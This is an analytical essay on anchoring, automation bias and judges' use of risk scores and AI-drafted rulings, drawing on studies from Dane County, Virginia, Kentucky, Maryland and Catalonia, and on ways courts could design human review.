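In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) describe an experiment they ran with US magistrate judges, who work in the federal trial courts. The judges read about a case in which a company's delivery truck had badly injured the plaintiff. The company admitted fault, so only the damages were in dispute. Half the judges first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The motion was frivolous, and nearly all of them denied it. They then awarded $882,000 on average, while judges who had not seen the motion awarded $1,249,000. Just having to consider the $75,000 figure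 seems to have lowered the average award by 29%.

In a later experiment, administrative law judges set damages for a woman whose supervisor had abused and fired her. Half of them read her remark that a plaintiff on a television court show had received $415,300. Those judges awarded a median of $50,000, compared with $6,250 for judges who read the same remark without the amount.

Rachlinski and his co-authors concede that such numbers might carry some information. A judge could take even a bad motion as a hint that the injury was minor. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), the German psychologists Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had tried to rule this out by making the number obviously meaningless. Englich explains in *Blind or Biased?* (2006) that judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then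 saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, with a note that the number was random. Those who saw the higher demand gave longer sentences.

In another version, the participants rolled dice to produce the demand themselves. The researchers had loaded the dice so that they showed three or nine. Sentences averaged roughly five months after the low roll and eight after the high one, although 79% of the participants called the demand irrelevant to their decision. (Other accounts often have judges throwing the dice, but it was junior lawyers with some courtroom experience.)

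*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) converts these results to a common measure, Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. It was 0.71 for the judges and prosecutors and 0.80 for the dice experiment. If sentences follow a bell curve, 0.80 means a person who rolled high would give a longer sentence than one who rolled low about 71% of the time, instead of the 50% expected if the dice had no effect. But the two experiments had only 39 and 52 participants, and the margin of error for the first extends almost to an effect of zero.

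Stronger evidence comes from Bystranowski and colleagues, who pooled 29 studies of legal decisions with 8,549 participants. The effect size was 0.91 in experiments that compared a high number with a low one, and 0.58 in those that compared a number with none. They found some signs that weaker results had gone unpublished, so the true effects may be smaller.

Legal training helped little, if at all. In the high-against-low experiments, the effect was 0.84 for professionals and 0.94 for lay people, a difference that could be due to chance. Englich reports that experienced judges' sentences were just as biased as those of junior lawyers, but the judges felt more certain about them. Whether the number was relevant also mattered little. Compared with no number, irrelevant numbers had an effect of 0.52 and relevant ones 0.59. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2026) report in *Anchoring’s Absurd Influence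 on Judging* that even a street address influenced the judgments of 563 judges.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review of 2,601 results from many fields, finds a large anchoring effect overall, but a small or absent one for numbers that people merely happen to see. In the classic experiments, people first say whether the right answer is higher or lower than the anchor. A screen that shows a proposed amount and asks the judge to accept or change it requires much the same comparison. Bystranowski and colleagues found an effect of 1.06 in legal experiments that asked for a comparison and 0.78 in those that did not. This difference could be chance, though, and it did not appear when they looked at experiments that included a group shown no number.

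### Signs of anchoring in a court's records

Psychologists disagree about why anchors work, and the explanation affects whether a court could detect one. One theory is that people first consider whether the proposed number might be right, which brings supporting facts to mind. A judge who sees a high demand would then remember more of what makes the crime serious, and the written reasons would change along with the sentence. Another theory is that the judge forms the same view of the crime but translates it into more months. Bystranowski and colleagues cite experiments in which a larger demand raised the damages without changing how severe people thought the injury was. If that is typical, an appeal court could read the judge's reasons closely and find no sign of the anchor.

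The clearest sign that a recommendation has too much influence on judges is that their decisions follow it even when an accidental error has made it wrong. Showing that judges move towards recommendations isn't enough, because a good recommendation deserves some weight.

Errors in Maryland's sentencing worksheets show how a recommendation can influence a judge even when it is wrong. Lawyers there fill in a worksheet that scores the crime and the defendant's record, then look up a recommended sentence in a table. Judges can ignore the recommendation, and fewer than half of all sentences fall within the recommended range. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2011) checked the arithmetic behind about 17,000 sentences and found errors in 10% of the recommendations. When an error made the recommendation too low, typically by 18 months, the sentence was nearly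 eight months shorter. Errors that made it too high typically added 27 months to the recommendation but only about four to the sentence.

The errors had no detectable effect in property crime cases, perhaps because judges see so many of these cases that they don't need the worksheet. If so, a machine's errors would probably do the most harm in unusual cases, where a machine trained on past files is also likely to make more errors.

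Some of the effect in Maryland may have come through the lawyers, who use the worksheets to negotiate pleas before the judge sees them. Both sides are supposed to agree to the final form, so either could have caught an error. One public defender told the researchers that his copy, the bottom sheet of six, was often hard to read.

### When the number comes from a machine

Two online experiments tested whether risk scores from COMPAS, the program in the Loomis case, work the same way. In the first, 225 people each read 40 short profiles of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. A third saw only the profiles, which included age, race, sex, charge and criminal record. Another third also saw the COMPAS scores. The rest saw the profiles and scores with a warning about possible racial bias, modelled on the one the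 Wisconsin Supreme Court requires.

The scores had no significant effect on accuracy. People were right 54.2% of the time without them, 51.0% with them, and 53.5% with the score and the warning. COMPAS alone was right 65% of the time, so participants would have been more accurate if they had copied its predictions.

The scores could have influenced participants without changing their accuracy, by leading them from right answers to wrong ones as often as the reverse. The second experiment measured influence directly. On a scale from 0 to 10, the researchers lowered each score by up to three points for one group and raised it by up to three for the other. Participants then gave their own risk scores for the same 40 defendants, which averaged 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second. The scores shown to the two groups differed by at most six points for any defendant, so at least a third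 of the difference carried over into participants' own estimates. By the researchers' own measure, the share was 57%.

So a score can change people's estimates without improving their predictions. A court that checked only whether its judges' accuracy had changed could miss this influence. The experiments also found no sign that the Wisconsin warning improves accuracy, and they did not test whether it reduces the score's influence on estimates.

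The participants were online workers paid one or three dollars for a survey, whereas a judge sees the defendant in person and has much more information. Judges in real courts often override risk scores, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance on them. The second experiment also had no comparison group without scores, so it can't show whether the low or the high scores had more influence.

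### Drafts that are easier to accept than to reject

None of these experiments gave a judge a machine-written draft ruling, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi leave drafting software out of their review. A draft may well anchor the judge, especially if it contains a sum of money or a prison term. It also makes accepting the proposed outcome less work than writing a different one.

Suppose a judge needs two hours to write a ruling and 20 minutes to read and sign a draft. A judge who disagrees with the draft's result has spent the 20 minutes and still has two hours of writing to do. With 30 other files waiting, the judge might decide that a mild doubt doesn't justify two more hours of work. Unlike anchoring, this time pressure needn't change the judge's opinion, and the judge may sign the draft knowing that it is weaker than it should be.

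A court could use its workload records to check whether judges accept drafts to save work. If they do, they will reject a smaller share of drafts in similar cases when the docket fills up, and their edits would tend to improve the wording and leave the result alone. If they accept drafts because the drafts are good, the share should stay about the same in busy and quiet weeks. A court could also test this on decided cases by giving some judges one draft and others two, one for each side, so that either result takes the same effort. If the judges with two drafts depart from the result the AI first proposed more often than the judges with one, the effort of writing a different decision was probably part of why judges agreed with the single draft.

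Software can create a similar imbalance. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. RisCanvi shows its assessment first, and an official then clicks one of two buttons to validate or modify it. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the people it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend.

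The high agreement rate is hard to interpret on its own, because many of the ratings may be correct low-risk ones, and an official might reasonably keep a high-risk rating for someone with an 18% chance of a violent crime. The larger problem is that the officials never record their own view, so nobody can tell whether they had one before they clicked. Agudo and colleagues suspect that this design encourages people to comply, and in their experiments wrong advice did more harm when people saw it before making their own judgment.

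One explanation of automation bias is that people use a system's output as a shortcut to avoid looking for other information. In a study of drug prescribing, errors rose by 56.9% when the software wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for the patient. A court could look for this bias by checking which pages its reviewers open. An attorney who accepts the system's answer of "not satisfied" without clicking on the quoted page has relied on the machine, whether or not it was right.

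### The faulty federal orders

The best-known American cases of courts accepting AI output uncritically date from 2025. Two federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors, according to PYMNTS's *Study Finds 60% of Federal Judges Incorporate AI in Court Work* (2026). The judges, one in New Jersey and the other in Mississippi, both told Senator Chuck Grassley in letters that the orders had gone out without the usual review in chambers.

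If so, these are poor examples of a draft steering a judge, because anchoring and automation bias affect a person who reviews the output, and here apparently nobody did. A court could prevent a repeat with a fairly simple rule that nothing goes on the docket until somebody has checked every citation, but that rule wouldn't help with a draft whose citations are accurate and whose result is doubtful.

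The errors in the two cases came to light because lawyers read the orders, noticed that something was wrong and told the court. When a debt claim goes unanswered, no one checks the order this way, so the two known cases are a poor guide to how many faulty orders courts have issued.

### Summaries that leave out what the judge would have noticed

Suppose a landlord sues to evict a tenant who stopped paying rent after the heating failed. The summary correctly lists the missed payments, the landlord's notices and the amount owed. It omits a letter on page 23 in which the tenant complained about the heating, because the tenant never mentioned it in the answer to the lawsuit. The judge might have asked about the letter after reading the whole file, but reads only the summary, sees an ordinary case of unpaid rent and rules for the landlord with no reason to feel unsure.

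In *Invisible Judgments* (2026), the federal magistrate judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell writes that preparing a case involves many small choices about how to frame the issue, arrange the events and select the precedents. Each choice makes some conclusions easier to reach than others. A judge doesn't examine every choice a law clerk makes in a memorandum. AI makes these choices in seconds and presents only the finished answer. She considers this far more dangerous than invented citations, even though she is optimistic about AI in courts and published the essay on the website of Thomson Reuters, which sells AI to courts.

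This mechanism is the hardest to find in ordinary records, because the judge has no recommendation to override and sincerely agrees with the summary. A court might notice that losing parties complain more often that the judge ignored an argument. It might also notice that judges who used to disagree about similar cases now agree, which looks like better consistency but could mean that they all see the same selection of facts.

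A court can test the summaries directly by using decided cases and giving some judges the summary and others the full filings. If the rulings based on the full filings mention important facts that the other rulings lack, the court can check whether the summary left those facts out. It should choose the important facts before anyone reads the rulings, because otherwise knowing who won will affect whether an omission looks deliberate or trivial.

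### Routine labels and rare mistakes

A label such as "routine" affects what the reviewer expects, even though it doesn't propose a result. An attorney who expects nothing unusual may check only that there is a declaration and not notice that the person who signed it worked for a different company.

The label's effect is easy to confuse with the effect of the quick track's shorter time limit. To separate them, the court would have to give reviewers the same files and the same time limit, and change only the label. If reviewers who see "routine" open fewer pages and find fewer defects, the label is reducing accuracy without saving time, and the court could hide it from them.

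Reviewers may also miss mistakes because they are rare. In experiments modelled on airport baggage screening, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. A legal file is very different from an X-ray image, so the effect may not be as large in a court. But an attorney who has confirmed 400 correct dates in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too.

Less careful review can cancel out some or all of the benefit of a better machine. Suppose a machine is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, so that 4% of all cases end with an uncorrected error. A new version is wrong in only 5% of cases, but reviewers come to trust it and catch just 10% of its errors. Now 4.5% of cases end with an error, slightly more than before. If the machine were wrong in only 2% of cases, the same weak review would leave errors in 1.8%, but almost all of the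 court's accuracy would then come from the machine.

A court can't tell from override counts whether reviewers are still checking carefully, because the counts fall both when the machine improves and when reviewers stop looking. The court could keep a fixed set of old files with known machine errors and mix some of them into the reviewers' work every few months. If reviewers catch fewer of these errors each time, their attention is probably slipping. If they catch more in the weeks after a well-publicised mistake and fewer later, the likely cause is that they check more carefully when they expect errors.

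### The comparison with a human first pass

Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that judges have always worked from other people's proposals. In *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts*, Ebbesen and Konecni (1975) studied how San Diego judges set bail, the sum a defendant must pay to go free before trial. They first gave 18 judges invented robbery cases. The bail these judges set depended most on the defendant's ties to the area, and also on the criminal record and the prosecutor's recommendation. Each extra $100 the prosecutor asked for raised the bail by about $22. The defence attorney's recommendation had no significant effect.

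The researchers then looked at 106 real cases. Local ties and criminal record no longer made any difference, and bail followed the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. Prosecutors based their recommendations mainly on the severity of the crime, so some of the agreement may have come from judges who independently took the same view of it. Still, these judges had seemed to weigh the facts for themselves when the cases were invented. Experiments with invented cases may therefore underestimate how far busy judges follow a recommendation, whether it comes from a person or a program.

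The same pattern appears with probation officers. Rachlinski and his co-authors cite a study in which judges and probation officers agreed on the sentence in more than 80% of cases. If judges followed a machine equally often, replacing the officer with the machine would change which mistakes they adopt, but not how often they defer. Software would at least have avoided the arithmetic errors on Maryland's worksheets.

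A judge knows that a prosecutor wants high bail and hears the defence argue for less, but nobody in the courtroom has the job of arguing against a machine's number, which may look neutral even when it isn't.

A court could make the comparison directly with decided cases. It would give half of its judges a clerk's memorandum and the other half a machine's, put the same mistake in both, and count how many rulings in each group repeat it. If the counts are about equal, the choice between clerk and machine depends mainly on which makes fewer mistakes.

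## What judges have done with risk scores

American criminal courts have used risk scores for more than twenty years, so there is better evidence about what judges do with them than about any other first pass. Researchers have run a randomised trial in a Wisconsin county and studied tens of thousands of sentences in Virginia. The judges in these studies often disagreed with the scores. That should reassure anyone who fears that judges will sign whatever a machine proposes, but the disagreements weren't necessarily wise. So far, the scores seem to have improved decisions very little.

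### How the Public Safety Assessment works

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a scoring formula for the first hearing after an arrest, when a judge decides whether the defendant must deposit money to go free until trial. Arnold Ventures, a foundation, paid for its development, and dozens of American jurisdictions have adopted it. The formula uses nine factors based on the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including earlier convictions and missed court dates. It leaves out race and sex and doesn't require an interview with the defendant.

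Each factor adds points, and a clerk could total them by hand. The results are one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for violent crime.

Each county writes its own table, the Decision Making Framework, which turns the scores into a recommendation for the judge according to local law, resources and tolerance for risk. Defendants with identical scores can therefore get different recommendations in different counties.

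### Do the scores predict anything?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask three questions about such tools, the easiest of which is whether they predict outcomes. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen released defendant who went on to miss court or reoffend had a higher score than one who did neither. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

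A review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, found values from 0.64 to 0.73, so these tools rank such a pair wrongly about three times in ten. The larger studies of sentencing tools found values from 0.57 to 0.75. Scores this accurate are useful, but a judge may often have good reason to disagree with them.

The AUC also measures only how well a tool ranks people, so a tool could score well and still overstate a 10% risk as 30%. Few studies check for this. Most studies count new arrests or convictions, which are less reliable measures than missed court dates because they depend on how much policing an area gets as well as on who commits crimes.

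### The case for large gains

It is harder to find out whether a machine predicts better than a judge, because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. The best-known attempt is Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues' *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe in some detail. The paper used bail decisions from a place where the law allowed judges to consider only the defendant's risk, which left fewer other reasons to jail someone.

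The court assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Lenient judges released some defendants whom strict judges would have jailed, and those defendants' behavior shows roughly how the strict judges' borderline defendants would have behaved if released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the team had to make assumptions and tried several.

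The team then simulated letting a machine-learning model make the decisions. The model could cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Racial gaps also shrank in the simulation.

Judges fell short mostly in their decisions about high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the range of predicted risk, rather than mainly the riskiest. Judges also seem to have given the current charge too much weight, since they tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to be too hard on low-risk people who faced a serious one.

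Even a model that only imitated the judges did better than they did, probably because it copied their habits without their inconsistency. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) similarly finds that small formulas capture most of what individual judges decide, but that judges sometimes differ sharply over similar defendants.

Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the data with weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases where judges make such mistakes would clearly improve outcomes, but whether it should decide every case depends on how one weighs the harm of jailing people against the harm they might do if released. The case for large gains is therefore strongest when the algorithm takes over some decisions, which no court in these studies let it do.

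### A randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison, tested giving risk scores to judges while leaving the decision to them. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered criminal cases in the order they arrived. If the number was even, court staff gave a printout of the PSA scores, the recommendation and the supporting record to the lawyers and the commissioner, the judicial officer who runs first hearings there. Odd-numbered cases had no printout. Only the clerk knew which number came next, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group.

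The commissioner's main choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a promise to return with no money down. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year, and Ben-Michael and colleagues later analysed a slightly updated version of the same data:

| | No printout | Printout |
|---|---|---|
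| Formula and commissioner both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Formula chose cash bail, commissioner a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Formula chose a signature bond, commissioner cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who had the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. But that figure appears to be the rate of agreement in cases where the commissioner never saw the recommendation, so it would not measure how often judges followed the recommendations.

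The commissioner and the formula agreed so often partly because they used much the same criminal record, and partly because most defendants get a signature bond anyway. If both had picked defendants at random, at the rates in the first column, they would still have agreed about 57% of the time.

The influence of the printout is the difference between the columns, 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. Given the sample size, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points. A court can't tell much about whether a machine influences its judges just from knowing that they agree with it 75% of the time. It also needs a group of cases in which the judges didn't see the output, to compare.

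The commissioner gave exactly 705 signature bonds in each group. The printout seems to have changed who had to pay, but not how many.

### Did the decisions get better?

A wrong decision could be a signature bond for someone who then misses court, or cash bail for someone who would have come back without it. Nobody can observe the second mistake directly. But because of random assignment, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If the commissioner gives signature bonds to more of those people when he has the printout, he must be demanding cash from fewer of them. Researchers can therefore compare the errors in the two groups without knowing the total number in either.

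Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. In the earlier version of the data, 211 of the 705 people with signature bonds in the group without printouts committed a new offence, compared with 202 of the 705 in the group with printouts.

The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covers all 30 months. It shows that the printout affected decisions about some defendants more than the average suggests. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45% got signature bonds with the printout and 58% without it. Most of the others had to pay $500 or less. In the printout group, 28% of defendants committed a new crime, against 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail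 and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly either.

Danser and colleagues conclude that the tool did no harm, though they suspect that its scores didn't separate risky from safe defendants very well. People who had to find up to $500 because of a high score might consider that a harm, especially if the score was a poor guide to their risk.

### One commissioner

The trial covered many cases, but Commissioner Jason Hanson conducted the "overwhelming majority" of the hearings, according to Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*. Each defendant's hearing took three to seven minutes.

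Hanson called the PSA "the best tool I have". He told the researchers he would be astonished if it turned out to have no effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail. A judge's impression that a tool helps seems to be weak evidence that it does.

He also said he looked first at the score for missing court and the missed dates behind it, and gave less attention to the county's recommendation, which he suspected came from a rushed debate about community standards. So the agreement figures compare his decisions with the part of the printout he trusted least. As he got used to the tool, he could also partly guess what the scores would have been in cases without a printout, which would make the two groups of cases more alike and hide some of the tool's influence.

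Other commissioners may have used the PSA differently. The Associated Press (2019) described a hearing in which Brian Asmus had to decide on a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date. Asmus called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, which favoured a signature bond. A score probably matters most in cases like this, where the judge has no strong view.

### Why the large gains have not appeared

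Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would behave better on cash bail than on a signature bond, and that the rest would do the same either way. If so, even a perfect score could have changed the result in only about one case in 20.

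Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a choice between jail and release, and jail stops people from missing court. The choice in Dane County, between cash bail and a signature bond, had less effect on who stayed in jail, because many people can pay their bail and a signature bond does not always mean release. *Triage Score* (2026), which uses a separate randomised trial of the PSA, points out that a defendant who owes no cash may stay in jail because the arrest broke the terms of release in another case.

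The simulation also used a better model than most courts have, and much of its advantage came from being more consistent than a large group of judges. Because one commissioner heard nearly every case, the tool had few differences between judges to remove. In the interim results, bail types and amounts varied less with the printout than without it, so the tool may have made Hanson's own decisions more consistent.

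Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that if the commissioner had automatically followed the PSA's recommendations, he would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. They also asked Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, to decide from the same facts, and its decisions were also too harsh. Newer models are far more capable, but they would still have only a dozen facts about each person to go on. In the analysis of missed court dates, the commissioner's decisions were clearly better than the PSA's recommendations only if one counts an unnecessary demand for cash as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better.

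Studies without random assignment show more favourable results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 such studies, which found that the odds of incarceration fell by 37% where courts used risk tools. They call this a small reduction, although in a county that incarcerates half its defendants, it would lower the share to about 39%. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, which is a better reason to doubt the benefit than the size of the reduction.

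Dane County shows how that bias can arise. Around the time it adopted the PSA, it also shortened the wait for a first hearing from about 65 hours to 48, cut back on drug tests and began texting people reminders of their court dates. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the effects of all these changes to the scores.

### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in the early 2000s because the legislature wanted to incarcerate fewer low-risk people. The score covers crimes such as fraud, larceny and drug offences. A low score leads to a recommendation for an alternative to jail, such as probation.

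Judges responded to the scores, but not as the legislature had hoped. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac 2024) found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. The working-paper version (Stevenson and Doleac 2019) reports that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, which shifted punishment between the groups without reducing the total. Stevenson and Doleac add that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

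Nobody knows exactly why the scores' influence faded. Judges may have decided that the scores were uninformative, or new judges may have had less training. A survey cited in Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) found that only 29% of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with the tool, while 22% were slightly familiar or unfamiliar.

That unfamiliarity matters most for young defendants. Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more, but many judges see it as a reason for mercy. A judge who doesn't know the formula includes age may give a 20-year-old a longer sentence for a score that is high mainly because of his age. The Washington Informer reports from the same research that defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison after the change, and that their sentences grew 12% longer relative to those of older people.

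Judges softened this effect by departing from the recommendations. Age, marital status, employment and race all helped predict these departures. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black defendants got longer sentences than the recommendations implied. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher and young people would have received relatively longer sentences. Whether the judges were wrong to depart from the recommendations depends partly on what punishment one thinks a 20-year-old deserves, which cannot be determined by predicting crime.

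Yi-Jen Ho of Tulane University studied more than 50,000 Virginia convictions and reached a somewhat more favorable conclusion. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, the recommendations made low-risk people 16% more likely to avoid jail for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Jail terms for people with such a recommendation fell by almost a month on average. These reductions could have occurred without a fall in total incarceration, since people with high scores may have been jailed more often or for longer.

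Ho also found that when the tool recommended an alternative to jail, judges refused it more often for Black defendants. Black defendants were 6% less likely than similar white defendants to get an alternative, and their jail terms were about a month longer on average. But the scores seemed to make judges treat men and women more equally.

About 14% of people reoffended when the judge accepted a recommendation against jail, compared with nearly 26% when the judge jailed them anyway. Ho takes this as evidence that following the tool reduces reoffending, but judges may have jailed those people because of something alarming in the file that the formula didn't count. If so, the higher figure would partly reflect good judgment about who was dangerous. Jail may also make people more likely to reoffend, and we can't tell these explanations apart from the two percentages alone.

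### Kentucky and the geography of bail

Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) cite Kentucky and Virginia as examples of how much these tools depend on the judges who use them. In Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), judges changed how they set bail at first, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits.

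The law made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges overrode that default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

Differences between rural and urban areas complicate statewide comparisons. Before the law took effect, rural defendants in Kentucky were about 8 percentage points more likely to wait for trial in jail than urban and suburban defendants. If judges in mostly white rural counties respond to a score differently from city judges, the state's racial gap will change even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

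### Which judges override well

Judges who override a risk score may be using information the formula leaves out, or they may be acting on prejudice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) tried to tell which by studying 62 judges who were randomly assigned cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that some of these judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it.

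The team then collected details from the case reports that the algorithm had not used. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, a plausible but weak predictor of failing to return to court. So both groups used extra information, but the better judges mostly picked information that mattered. The sample is small, but a court could use this finding by telling judges which of their reasons for overriding the algorithm turn out to be right.

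Judges also differ widely in how often they override a tool's recommendations. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, found that when the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. About half of this variation was unrelated to any characteristic of the judges that the researchers could observe, such as age or previous job.

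Judges who often followed the tool released more than three times as many people as judges who seldom did, with no difference in the reoffending rate and smaller racial gaps in detention. If the two groups had comparable cases, the judges who seldom followed the tool were jailing a lot of people for no gain in safety. The difference between judges also makes it risky to generalise from the Dane County trial, since the result might have been quite different with another commissioner.

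### Why draft rulings may be different

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this evidence should ease fears of automation bias, especially since Virginia's judges relied on the scores less over time. That seems about right for risk scores. These judges did not simply follow the scores, although their independence sometimes cancelled the savings and sometimes hurt Black defendants. But there are several reasons to expect judges to defer more to draft rulings than to scores.

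A judge in Dane County could ignore the printout without extra work, since announcing a signature bond takes no longer than announcing cash bail, but a judge who rejects a draft ruling has to write another one. A score also covers only one part of the decision, while a draft covers all of it and gives reasons. The commissioner in Dane County still had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and he often asked the prosecutor and defence lawyer to explain why they disagreed with the printout.

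The influence of risk scores on Virginia judges faded, but the same may not happen with drafting tools. Judges may have lost interest in the scores because they found them uninformative, which would be a reasonable response to a weak tool. A good drafting tool would be right most of the time, so judges might rely on it more over time.

Mistakes would also be harder to count. A court can see whether a released defendant comes back, but no later event proves that a contract judgment was wrong. A court could still borrow the Dane County trial's method and show judges the draft only in even-numbered cases. If plaintiffs won 70% of those cases and 60% of the odd-numbered ones, the court would know that the drafts were changing results. To learn whether the changes were improvements, it would need experienced judges to reread the files without knowing which ones had come with a draft.

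## Arranging the judge's review so that it stays a decision

Even if judges defer more to drafts than they did to risk scores, a court can still choose when the judge sees the draft, what appears beside it and how long the judge has to review it. The laws on human oversight leave most of these choices open. Researchers have tested some of these choices, with somewhat disappointing results.

### Who goes first

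The obvious remedy for anchoring is to have the judge form a view before seeing the AI's output. Agudo and colleagues tested this in two online experiments modelled on RisCanvi, the Catalan system for rating prisoners' risk.

In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases. Each came with seven witness statements that pointed the same way, and participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave the right rating in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group judged first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it.

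In the third case, 66% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the wrong rating. But after the first group saw the wrong rating, the share who were right fell to 43%, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34% at the same step.

Few people in either group adopted the AI's answer (10 of 74 and 15 of 76). Most of those who answered incorrectly chose "medium", as if to compromise between the witnesses' accounts and the AI's answer.

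In the second experiment, 260 participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 in nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three of them. In those three cases, when the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, while people who had already seen the wrong rating put it at 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. Once everyone had seen the AI's rating, the order again made no difference, and 31% of one group and 30% of the other got all three of these cases right. Seeing a correct rating first had helped in the first experiment, but it made no significant difference in the second.

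So judging first protected people's initial view, but not their final decision when they had to answer again with the machine's answer on the screen. Agudo and colleagues suggest using the AI as a second opinion and referring disagreements to a third party, such as an auditor or a committee. A simpler option would be to treat the judge's first view as the decision unless the judge can point to something in the file that changed it. Nobody seems to have tested this option, and the study's participants were lay people with nothing at stake.

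Other evidence supports the remedy a little more. In an experiment on pretrial risk that Agudo and colleagues cite, people were most accurate when they made a prediction both before and after they saw the algorithm's. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) showed 312 people an anchor number either before or after the information they needed, and found that the anchor influenced their estimates less when it came last. On average, their estimates were 68% as far from the anchor as the true value was when it came last, compared with 51% when it came first.

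Wu and Lin, who studied criminal cases in Shanghai for *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, also propose that judges form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. The city's "206" system recommends whether to detain a suspect and predicts the sentence. Wu and Lin report that prosecutors who see the predicted sentence first find it very hard to depart from it. They also propose giving access to defence lawyers, who currently have none. Cases with AI assistance took 23% less time, although some of that may be because prosecutors used it in simpler cases.

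In the earlier example, a judge needs two hours to write a ruling and 20 minutes to read and sign a draft. Suppose that reading the file and deciding takes another 40 minutes. Without AI, the case takes 160 minutes. With AI, it takes 20 minutes if the judge only reads and signs the draft, and 60 if the judge decides before reading it. Deciding first therefore uses 40 of the 140 minutes saved, or 29%, for the judging itself.

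Checking a file alone before seeing the assistant's answers looks much less efficient for debt claims, where nearly all the work is finding things in the file. The law students in the Los Angeles trial took about 5.8 minutes per file without the assistant and 4.3 with it. Doing the whole check alone first and then comparing answers would have eliminated that saving.

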